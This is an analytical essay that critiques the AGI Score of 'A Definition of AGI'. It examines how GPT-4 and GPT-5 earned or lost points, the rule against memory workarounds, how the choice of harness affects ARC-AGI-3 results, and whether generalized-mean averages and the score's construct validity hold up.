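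There is a good case for counting the senses, because the definition is about versatility and a well-educated adult can usually follow a conversation and describe a picture. But the comparison with GPT-4 mixes a model becoming better at something with a company adding a kind of input. Khoja and Hiscott refer to "image support" and "audio support", which sound more like product features than gains in intelligence.

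GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is a better baseline for progress in vision because it accepts images. Most of the older visual results that Khoja and Hiscott report are for GPT-4o, not for the GPT-4 that scored 27%. They compare the vision of the previous generation of models to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognize objects and describe the scene but too short to count things or mentally rotate a shape. Recognizing objects or describing scenes earns 2 of the 4 points for perception. If the comparison fits GPT-4o, that model would already have had the same 2 points as GPT-5, although GPT-5 is much better at spatial puzzles. The vision score therefore depends mostly on whether a model can process images at all, and reflects very little of the improvement after that.

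### Test results behind the missing points

GPT-5's largest single loss is the 10 points for long-term memory storage, where it scores zero because it starts every session afresh. It lost another 16 points in Working Memory, Visual Processing and Auditory Processing through failures with images and sound. These failures may also explain some of the losses in other domains.

For several of these cells, Khoja and Hiscott report results that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out:

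| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (subset) | Spatial reasoning | 43.8% | 70.8% | 88.9% | Above 80% |
| MindCube | Keeping track of one's position | 38.8% | 59.7% | Higher than GPT-5 | Above 90% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | Not given | Over 30% | Lower than any model | Under 5% |
| IntPhys 2 | Whether a video is physically plausible | Not given | Best models slightly above chance | Not given | Above 85% |

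In internal tests at the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5 closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o and people on SPACE. Even a pass on SPACE would not earn GPT-5 the 2 points for visual reasoning, because that cell has four other benchmarks, and Khoja and Hiscott give no results for them.

IntPhys 2 explains GPT-5's score for perception, because full marks depend partly on spotting implausible videos. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance, which is 50% if half of the videos are plausible. That failure alone would hold GPT-5 at 2 points, however well it recognizes and describes images. Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer, and others have argued that understanding how the physical world behaves may take more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to bring large improvements here, arguing that general progress in AI raises scores on many benchmarks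 at once. A score near chance gives their view little support, because it shows no trend of improvement to extrapolate.

GPT-5 scored 2 of the 3 points for generating images and video. It most likely earned them for simple and complicated images and missed the one for short videos. It scored no points for visual scanning.

MindCube relates to one of the four points for visual working memory. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on it, far below the pass mark, so its single visual point must be for remembering a set of images, editing an image step by step, or answering questions about a film. GPT-5 has no points for working memory in sound, where a system might have to say whether a new clip contains one of several voices it heard earlier, or repeat a sentence with a sigh in the middle. Khoja and Hiscott expect the gap in sound to close sooner than the one in vision.

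In Auditory Processing, GPT-5 earned all 4 points for turning speech into text, including noisy recordings, and 2 of the 3 points for its voice. Natural-sounding speech is worth 2 points and smooth conversation 1, so it probably spoke well enough but paused too long or interrupted. It failed the tests of speech sounds, rhythm and music. These weaknesses may come from a lack of effort. Khoja and Hiscott point out that the voice models of Sesame AI, a startup, were far better than those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the big companies knew how to improve but had other priorities. They think better audio data and shorter delays would fill much of the gap.

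GPT-5 lost 6 points for memory retrieval, 4 for hallucinations and 2 for fluency. To earn the 4 points, its hallucination rate would have to fall to less than a sixth of the reported level. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's Claude models made things up far less often at the time, so the methods of 2025 could achieve a better result than GPT-5's. GPT-4 also lost 2 points for fluency. Four of the six fluency tasks need only text, such as listing words that rhyme with "tone". Both models very likely missed the other two, which are naming objects in a slideshow at speed and drawing as many designs as possible.

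### Is the induction gap about reasoning or about sight?

GPT-5 is missing 2 of the 4 points for induction. Khoja and Hiscott argue that the problem is perception, because top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get a written description instead of the image, even though the logic of the puzzle is the same.

This is good evidence, but it is incomplete because whoever writes the description decides which features to mention, such as the number of shapes, their shading and the direction they face. Someone who solves a puzzle from an image has to pick out these features unaided, and noticing which ones matter is part of finding the rule. A model that does well with a description has shown that it can finish the reasoning after a person has picked out the features.

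Khoja and Hiscott's other evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. When an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the puzzles' logic, which a person would hardly notice, the models' results dropped sharply. But a larger grid gives a model more input to process, as Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge, and long inputs can cause errors for reasons unrelated to sight. The comparison on Raven's matrices therefore supports their argument better.

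If they are right, better vision would earn points in On-the-Spot Reasoning as well as in Visual Processing and Working Memory, but it would not earn the missing point for adaptation. Neither Khoja and Hiscott nor Hendrycks and colleagues report how many errors GPT-5 made on the card-sorting test.

### Speed and the "Auto" mode

GPT-4 and GPT-5 each get 3 points for Speed, one each for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott say GPT-5 is much faster than people at all three, but it gets no extra points for this because a system gets full credit for matching an average well-educated adult. One suggested measure for reading speed is how quickly a model begins to answer after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. That is roughly 75,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about five hours.

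Hendrycks and colleagues explain the other 7 points by saying that GPT-4 lacks the senses for many of the tests and that GPT-5 is slow with images and sound. This can't be the whole explanation, because all their examples for two of the seven cells are plain text. One cell involves finding the largest of four numbers or the mismatched names in two lists, and the other involves judging which of two words comes first in the alphabet. The delay before a model's first word may have made it slower than a person, or the examiners may also have used images. The reason for these zeros is unclear because the paper gives no times for either model or for people.

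GPT-5's result also depends on how long it thinks, which in "Auto" mode depends on whether the router picks the fast or the slow model. The authors count unnecessary thinking time against the limit in the speed tests, and Khoja and Hiscott observe that GPT-5 sometimes reasons through tasks that need little thought. GPT-5 can therefore lose a point for speed if the router picks the wrong model.

Auto mode can help the total as well. A setting that always reasoned at length would probably protect GPT-5's 17 points for reasoning and mathematics but put its 3 points for speed at risk. A setting that always answered at once would have the opposite effect. With Auto, the slow model can earn points on hard problems and the fast one on simple tasks, so the total may be higher than either model could reach alone. Using Auto for the test is defensible, because people also decide how long to think about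 a question, and ordinary users have Auto too. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't give a separate score for each model, which would have shown how much of the 57% depends on switching between them.

### From 58% to 57%

The point that separates the announced 58% from the paper's current 57% comes from Working Memory, but no cell in that domain changed.

In the summary table of an early version, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 5 for Working Memory. In the detailed table a few pages later, they gave it 4: 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combinations. The current version has the same four detailed scores and the same totals for the other nine domains, so the researchers seem to have corrected the summary to match the details without grading GPT-5 again. They don't explain the original 5, which could be a copying error or left over from an earlier grading.

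Khoja and Hiscott were already using 57% on October 22, the day after the paper appeared. Fourati kept 58% in a version that cites material from late November. The cells in Fourati's own appendix give the lower figure. They put GPT-5 at 100% for text, 0% for sound, 25% for vision and 50% for combinations, and with the weights of the AGI Score this comes to

2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 points.

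So 58% and 57% describe the same performance by the same model, and only 57% agrees with the cells.

The standard for General Knowledge also changed between the two versions, from what is familiar to "most members of society" to what is familiar to "most well-educated people". Both models kept the same points, even though the new wording describes a more educated group.

### Results the authors did not publish

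Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how many people graded the models, how often they ran each test, or how much the results varied. They also don't publish the models' answers to individual questions. For GPT-4, they give the year 2023 but no exact version.

These omissions affect the points GPT-5 won more than those it lost. Nearly all the benchmark results from Khoja and Hiscott explain failures, and most of the successes have no figure. GPT-5 has 12 points for common sense, algebra, deduction, theory of mind and speech recognition. Each of these cells has a named test with an exact pass mark, but neither source gives GPT-5's result on any of those tests. Neither gives a result for the point for reading whole documents either, so readers have to trust that GPT-5 met the limit on hallucinations or persuaded the examiner in some other way.

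Repeat runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose GPT-5 is right at the pass mark in five all-or-nothing cells worth 2 points each, and so passes each in half of all runs. Each cell then has a standard deviation of 1 point, and if the five results are independent, their total has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points. A second run could easily give 55% or 59% with the same model and grader. Nobody outside the project can tell whether GPT-5 was that close to the pass mark in five cells, one, or none.

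## The zero for long-term memory and the rule against workarounds

GPT-5 got no points for long-term memory storage, although ChatGPT, the OpenAI product that runs on it, already had a memory feature. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, ChatGPT became able to save facts for later conversations in April 2024 and to draw on past chats in April 2025. The zero therefore depends on what counts as the system's own memory.

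### How examiners test memory

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same basic procedure for all nine tasks in the domain. An examiner presents some material, and the system goes through "48 hours' worth of experiences", or a week's worth for some tasks. The examiner then asks about the material in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Without the new session, the system could reread the material in its context window, so the examiner would be testing working memory.

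One task is to pair names with faces. Suppose an examiner shows the system six photographs, each with a full name. The system then does two days' worth of other things, such as answering emails and looking at other pictures. The examiner opens a new session and shows the six faces again, mixed with a few strangers. For each face, the system has to give the name or say it hasn't seen the person. In a harder version, the examiner gives a name and the system has to produce the face. GPT-5 alone can't do either version, because it starts the new session with an empty context window.

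Other tasks include retelling the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeating a limerick, and following a data-cleaning procedure from a week earlier. In one task, the user asks for the Oxford comma, and a week later the system has to use it without a reminder.

### The case against workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to make up for a missing ability. One of the two memory workarounds they discuss is keeping everything in a very long context window, as programmers do when they load an entire codebase. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

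The other workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the window before the model answers. In their view, this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of private experiences that grows over time. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights for a model whose original weights stay fixed.

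*Continual Learning*, a 2025 essay, defends the zero on similar grounds and adds that models have no "structured control over external memory". Products have since narrowed that gap. Reece (2026) describes 7 MB of notes that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex keeps in small text files, and calls this kind of memory "almost indistinguishable from learning".

An experiment supports the view that having a fact in the context window is not the same as remembering it. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion with 40 users for four months and collected 72 moments when a user referred to an earlier conversation. With the whole history in its window, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the earlier facts but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its ordinary replies. When one user planned to relax with music the companion had recommended, the model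 wished the user a peaceful moment but named none of the artists, although it could name them when asked.

The 7.9% figure overstates the problem, because a good reply wouldn't mention every relevant fact. When a reply only had to show some memory of the topic, the model succeeded 22.2% of the time, which is still poor. But Sumida and colleagues found this weakness by testing for it, and an examiner could do the same without banning long context windows.

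### Why is written reasoning allowed?

If examiners applied the rule against workarounds consistently, it would affect much more than memory. A reasoning model writes out steps that hold results it couldn't otherwise keep track of, using a strength in reading and writing to make up for a weakness in logic. That fits the definition of a workaround, and it also takes a lot of computation. Yet the examiners allowed it, and many of GPT-5's 17 points for reasoning and mathematics probably depend on it.

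The best defense of allowing a model written reasoning but not a document store is that this matches the conditions of a human test. Someone taking a memory test may think silently, which is like written reasoning, but may not look at a notebook, which is like a document store.

This works for people because a person is clearly separate from a notebook, but software has no such boundary. A LoRA adapter, which contains numbers, and a folder of notes, which contains sentences, can both be files that a company stores and loads when a user returns. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why that difference should matter if the system behaves equally well with either. Under their rule, a model with a separate memory store could match an adult on every task in the list and never reach 100%.

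They graded GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which switches between models, and they allow web search for current affairs, even though they call search a workaround for poor recall. So they score reasoning and current affairs on the whole system, but memory on the model alone.

"A Definition of AGI" doesn't explain how its authors handled ChatGPT's memory feature when they graded GPT-5. They may have switched it off, counted it as an external tool, or tested it and found it failed. One of the tasks is to recall a phone number, which a user could simply ask ChatGPT to save, so a zero on all nine tasks suggests that they excluded the feature.

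### Cost and time as reasons for the ban

The cost argument applies to long context windows but not to stored notes. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares models that reread whole conversations with a memory system that condenses each conversation into short facts. The long-window models recalled more on most benchmarks, but the memory system became cheaper after about ten interactions. Costs also fall over time, so under a limit based on cost, a workaround could later count as a real ability without any change in what the system can do. The AGI Score doesn't otherwise deduct points for expense.

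The argument about time is better. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 480,000 words in two days, or about 640,000 tokens, which would fit in a context window of a million tokens. A week of reading would come to about 2.2 million tokens and would not fit. Khoja and Hiscott also say that long windows are impractical over weeks or months.

A week-long test will show if a system can't remember something after a week, so the ban on workarounds adds nothing in that case. If the system can remember it, the objection doesn't apply. Examiners can't usefully decide which parts of a system to allow by looking at cost or time.

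### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

Astra's two results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show how much such a decision can matter. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the harnesses differ and gives scores for each level of reasoning effort.

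| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap at the same setting is almost as large. The amount of reasoning strongly affects the score with the standard harness but hardly matters with the harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning. Most of the lost points seem to come from losing that reasoning, since the model could solve nearly all the games when it was kept. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

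OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that gives its models higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm the effect.

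The retained reasoning is a record that software stores and gives back to the model, which is also how many memory features work. A strict ban on workarounds would therefore rule out the 99.9% result. But people who play these games also remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so the harness that keeps the reasoning seems closer to the conditions people play under. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness.

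None of this shows that Astra has long-term memory, because the test doesn't involve recalling anything in a new session days later. In the AGI Score, the choice of harness would directly affect only the single point for adaptation.

### A rule that examiners could apply

ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. It keeps extra tools such as code execution off by default and declares any exceptions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also lists both of Astra's figures.

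Some software help does deserve to be banned. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar game environment with a harness hand-built for that environment, but 0% in an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the first result came from the people who built the harness. A general memory feature is different, because nobody has to adapt it to each task.

For the AGI Score, examiners could fix one configuration before they start and use it for all 47 cells. They would allow any part that comes with the product, as long as nobody built it for the test, so the score would describe what a user gets. They would also publish a second score with memory and search turned off, which would be closer to what the model can do alone.

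This would also affect the hallucination score. Khoja and Hiscott point out that models answer the SimpleQA questions without the internet. With search on throughout, a system could look up the answers and might earn the 4 points for hallucinations. Including the 10 points for memory storage, the choice between scoring a model and scoring a whole system could change GPT-5's total by as much as 14 points.

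### What product memory might earn

The memory features of 2025 and 2026 would probably score zero under the rule against workarounds. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest design, which is common in deployed products. The software keeps a set of statements about the user and puts all of them in the prompt with each new question, so it uses the context window as storage.

If examiners allowed such features, systems could earn some points. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They gave each product invented personal details that were too unusual to guess, and asked about them later. All five stored personal facts for later sessions, which is similar to an AGI Score task that requires the system to remember the jobs and hobbies of fictional people. All five also revealed some details after the researchers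 had deleted them, so an examiner who reuses an account can't be sure that nothing remains from earlier sessions.

OpenAI's own tests are the closest match for accuracy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. These tests don't follow the AGI Score's protocol, which uses fixed intervals and includes pictures and sounds, so they support only a rough estimate for each task.

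| Task | Points | Chance of passing with 2026 product memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linking names, faces, voices and facts | 2 | Low for faces and voices, because ChatGPT's profile is prose |
| Following preferences unprompted | 1 | Uncertain, at 71.3% on OpenAI's test |
| Carrying out a named procedure | 1 | Good, if the product saves the steps |
| Recalling a story | 1 | Good, since the gist is enough |
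| Recalling a movie | 1 | Low, because the model has to process the whole film first |
| Recalling events and their order | 1 | Uncertain, because condensed notes often lose exact times |
| Repeating a short text exactly | 1 | Good, if the product saves it word for word |
| Recalling a set of words or images | 1 | Uncertain, with a 90% requirement for word lists |
| Reproducing a design | 1 | Low, for the same reason as faces |

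On this estimate, product memory would earn between 3 and 6 of the 10 points. That would raise the total for a system with GPT-5's other scores from 57% to between 60% and 63%, though replacing the zero would raise the total more under some other ways of averaging. A strict examiner who required 90% on every task might still give no points, since none of OpenAI's published scores is that high. Even without the ban, GPT-5 would probably have lost at least 4 points for memory storage.

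## What adding up the domains does to the result

Each of the ten domains has a tenth of the total weight, so a system that can't store long-term memories loses at most 10 points. GPT-5 lost all 10 points for long-term memory storage but earned 10 for vision and hearing combined. A system with full marks for long-term memory storage and none for vision or hearing, but otherwise like GPT-5, would have the same total of 57%.

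Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth, without claiming that they matter equally. They call this "one of many possible configurations" and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total, which they provide for convenience, could mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

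The AGI Score adds up the domain scores, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is "constrained by its weakest components", and Khoja and Hiscott write that the full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, that would make the lowest domain score the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get 0%, which would hide all the progress between them. The plain sum has the opposite fault because it gives the tenth point in mathematics the same value as the first point in memory.

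Each domain is worth at most 10 points, which limits how far a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A system that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that can do undergraduate calculus. Any total above 90% requires some points in every domain, and 100% requires full marks in all of them. The averaging method therefore doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, only how close the others seem to be.

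### A stricter average

In October 2025, Fourati proposed replacing the plain average with a family of averages called generalized means. With x₁ to x₁₀ as the domain scores, the formula is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). As p goes toward minus infinity, M_p approaches the lowest score.

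For example, the ordinary average of 90% and 10% is 50%, but the result at p = 0.5 is 40%. The table also gives the two models' results, recalculated from the current domain scores and rounded.

| p | Name | Scores of 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | No common name | 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18% | 0% | 0% |

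The row for p = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. Take the square root of each domain score, average the ten roots, and square the result. For GPT-5, in the usual order of the domains, the roots are

9.49 + 10 + 10 + 8.37 + 6.32 + 0 + 6.32 + 6.32 + 7.75 + 5.48 = 70.05

The square roots of GPT-5's domain scores average 7.005, and squaring that gives 49%. GPT-4's average 3.93, which gives 15.4%. Fourati reports 50% and 16%. Fourati's GPT-5 figure is higher because it starts from the earlier total of 58%, but GPT-4's 15.4% should round to 15%.

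Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. The proposed score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The coherence score is the area under the graph of M_p against p, divided by the width of the range of p. A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. An uneven system scores below its average. Fourati reports about 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. With the corrected domain scores, GPT-5 gets about 23%.

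Raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces any score below 0.000001 with that number. The paper defines scores as running from 0 to 100, but its 16% result for GPT-5 at p = 0 is correct only if they run from 0 to 1, which makes the minimum score 0.0001%. On the 0 to 100 scale, the result would be 10%.

### The evidence for the stricter average

Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, for example that reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory. Fourati also cites the correlations among broad abilities, but these show only that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, not that the weakest ability limits the rest. The argument also fits language models poorly. GPT-5 got 4 of 10 points for working memory and none for memory storage, yet it got 7 for reasoning and full marks in mathematics.

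Fourati also cites results on two hard reasoning benchmarks as support for the coherence measure. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, one version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7%.

The agreement between GPT-5's coherence score and its ARC-AGI-2 result is probably a coincidence. Benchmark designers decide how hard their questions are, so easier puzzles would have given GPT-5 a higher percentage. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test whether a system remembers anything from an earlier session, yet the zero for memory storage is the main reason GPT-5's coherence score is so low. If GPT-5 gained long-term memory, its coherence score would rise sharply, but its result on the puzzles might not change.

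### How much one zero matters

Fourati simulates a possible successor to GPT-5 that gets 30% for memory storage and has the same scores as GPT-5 in everything else. The coherence score rises substantially, which Fourati presents as a strength of the measure. But a much smaller improvement has nearly the same effect, as these recalculated figures show:

| System | Plain sum | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
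| GPT-4 | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with 1 point for memory storage | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage | 60% | 54% |
| Full marks in nine domains, 0 for memory storage | 90% | 38% |

A system could earn the first point by repeating a limerick after two days. That point would add 25 percentage points to GPT-5's coherence score, more than the 16 it gained over GPT-4 through all its improvements in reasoning, mathematics, vision and hearing. The next two points would add only 6 percentage points.

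The last row is the example from Hendrycks and colleagues. A score of 38% reflects the damage from amnesia better than 90% does, but it is hard to defend scoring a system with nine perfect domains 10 points below a GPT-5 that has learned to repeat a limerick.

Even that ranking depends on the floor. If the lowest possible score were 1% instead of 0.0001%, the system with nine perfect domains would get 56% and overtake the improved GPT-5, which would stay at 48%. A floor of 1% is no less reasonable than one of 0.0001%, because a test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish either from zero. The range of p matters as well:

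| Settings for the coherence score | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 0.0001%, p from −1 to 1 (Fourati's choice) | 7% | 23% |
| Floor 1%, p from −1 to 1 | 12% | 36% |
| Floor 0.0001%, p from 0 to 1 | 14% | 45% |

Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 because lower values of p pull M_p toward the weakest score, and p = 1 alone can hide severe failures. These reasons support a moderate range, but not this one in particular. If a system scores zero in any domain, M_p is close to zero for nearly all negative values of p in the range, so including them cuts the score roughly in half.

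Fourati also recalculates each domain score as a geometric mean of its cells, which lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to about 1% and, with the original weights, its reasoning score from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But most of the fall in reasoning comes from GPT-5 missing the single point for adaptation, which is measured by a card-sorting test. That test is a slim basis for so large a difference, since the same calculation without the adaptation cell gives 73%.

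### Other weights

The plain sum has no floor or exponent, but someone still has to choose its weights. The recalculations below use the same model results and change only the weight of each part.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 27% | 57% |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Equal weights for the cells within each domain | 26% | 53% |
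| Working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval counted twice | 25% | 50% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one domain | 19% | 47% |

Removing vision, hearing and speed is defensible because it leaves a score that is mostly about knowledge, thought and memory. GPT-4 gains slightly more from this than GPT-5, since it had no vision or hearing points to lose. Merging the two long-term memory domains is also defensible, since older versions of CHC theory combine them. This helps GPT-5 because half the weight of its worst domain goes to the others.

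The last row goes the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that models do best in areas that draw on vast amounts of training data, naming general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from these three domains. CHC theory supports scoring them separately, because people can be good at one and poor at another. For a language model, though, they may largely measure the same thing, and counting them as one domain would put GPT-5 below 50%.

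Whether GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI depends on the weights. With enough weight on reading and mathematics, or on memory storage, its score could be almost anything between 0% and 100%. Khoja and Hiscott's description, "roughly halfway", is safer, but the stricter averages give much lower figures.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights, exponent or floor can put GPT-4 ahead. The size of the lead varies with the method. GPT-5 has nearly twice GPT-4's score when vision, hearing and speed are left out, and more than three times its coherence score. The two models would look similar only if nearly all the weight went to general knowledge, memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5 also falls short of 100% whenever any domain other than mathematics or reading and writing has weight.

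This kind of certainty is unusual, because in most pairs of models each has some advantage over the other. Fourati also applied the coherence score to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2% to 56.5% on a plain average, but Claude leads by 42% to 40% on the geometric mean. The reversal comes mainly from a benchmark on understanding screenshots, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. If two models with AGI Scores this close had such different strengths, the choice of average could determine which one ranked higher.

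Gemini 3 Pro led on both measures, with a plain average of 72% and a coherence score of 67%. The stricter coherence score was only 5 points lower because none of the model's 17 results was near zero. On the AGI Score's domains, GPT-5's coherence score was 34 points below its plain average.

### The case for the plain sum

The simplest argument for adding up the domains is that the result is easy to follow. If a later model scores 61%, a reader can look up which cells supplied the 4 points it gained over GPT-5. With the coherence score, by contrast, the value of a point in one domain depends on the scores in all the others. Adding also has a precedent in human testing. The Wechsler scales, among the most widely used IQ tests, add up subtest scores to get an overall IQ. This works better for people than for language models, because people rarely have full marks in mathematics and no long-term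 memory.

A stronger argument is that the coherence score depends too heavily on disputable domain scores, such as the zero for memory storage. Giving GPT-5 three points for its product's memory feature would raise the plain sum from 57% to 60%, but it would raise the coherence score from 23% to 54%. An average this sensitive to zeros needs domain scores that are very accurate near zero, and hand grading with all-or-nothing cells doesn't provide them.

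Because of those all-or-nothing cells, the AGI Score already penalizes unevenness somewhat, so the stricter average penalizes it a second time.

Fourati is right that a sum can make an uneven system look more capable than it is, but the proposed replacement is no less arbitrary. It requires choosing an exponent and a floor instead of weights, and those choices are harder to notice and can matter more. Fourati also says no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the plain average alongside the coherence score. Comparing systems with people separately on each ability, as Burnell and colleagues propose, wouldn't require any weights.

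A short summary that gives both the total and the lowest domain score would avoid most of the problems of combining the domains into one number. GPT-5's result would be 57%, with 0% for long-term memory storage. Readers would see the amnesia in the second figure without needing a formula. If an examiner later gave GPT-5 one point for repeating a limerick, the two figures would rise only to 58% and 10%.

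## Whether the percentage measures general intelligence

However examiners combine the ten domain scores, the result means little unless the tests measure what their makers say they measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does this its construct validity.

### Tests designed for people

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed the definition in December 2025 on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that psychologists developed these tests to measure something about people, so anyone who gives them to machines has to validate them again. Bender doubts that they are valid even for people.

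Bender jokes that a short Python script would be "1% AGI" because it could do one of the working-memory tasks, which is to add a number to a list of three and reverse the list. A person has to hold four numbers in mind while rearranging them, so their mistakes help show the limits of their memory. The script would do the task without error, but that wouldn't be evidence about memory.

A script that only appends and reverses would not earn the point, because the same cell also includes requests to remove a color from a list or find the overlap of two sets of numbers, all in ordinary language. A system that handles all the requests in the cell has shown a real skill, whether or not "memory" is the right name for it.

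Hendrycks and colleagues also anticipate part of the objection. In people, scores on reasoning tests strongly predict results on other mental tests, but they write that this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They therefore treat the matrix puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning, not as a strong proxy for overall intelligence, and give reasoning the same 10 points as every other domain.

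A psychologist can guess a lot about a person from one good test, but much less about a language model. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people. Someone who is two standard deviations above average in the first will, on average, be 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average in the second. Only about 1 in 3,800 such people would be at least two standard deviations below average in the second, compared with 1 in 44 if the abilities were unrelated. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, which would be very strange in a healthy person but was normal for the language models of 2025.

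But besides making claims about tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", and their ban on workarounds makes sense only if it matters how a system gets its answers. Showing that a system has these abilities requires more evidence than a list of the tests it passed.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) discusses the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring from a machine's human-level results that it works the way a human does. Its main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments and proposed as a candidate unified theory of the mind. When Da Pelo and colleagues gave language models without that training information about the structure of one decision task, the models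 matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. So a model's close match with human behavior doesn't reveal how the model works. The paper isn't about the AGI Score, but the same reasoning applies to the claim that GPT-5 solves a matrix puzzle with the ability a person would use.

To validate the tests for machines, researchers would have to grade many models and check whether scores within a domain rise and fall together and predict success at other tasks that seem to need the same ability. Two models are too few, because a straight line always fits two points, so any two measures on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ will correlate perfectly, at +1 or −1. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found high correlations between models' capabilities and the amount of computation used to train them. That is a kind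 of common factor, but it could reflect the size of the training run rather than anything like human general intelligence.

For now, the safest reading is that the score records which of the listed tasks a system can do.

### "Percent of what?"

The literal answer to Bender's question is that the score is a percentage of the points on the list. It is misleading as a measure of how far a model has progressed toward AGI, because some points are harder to earn than others.

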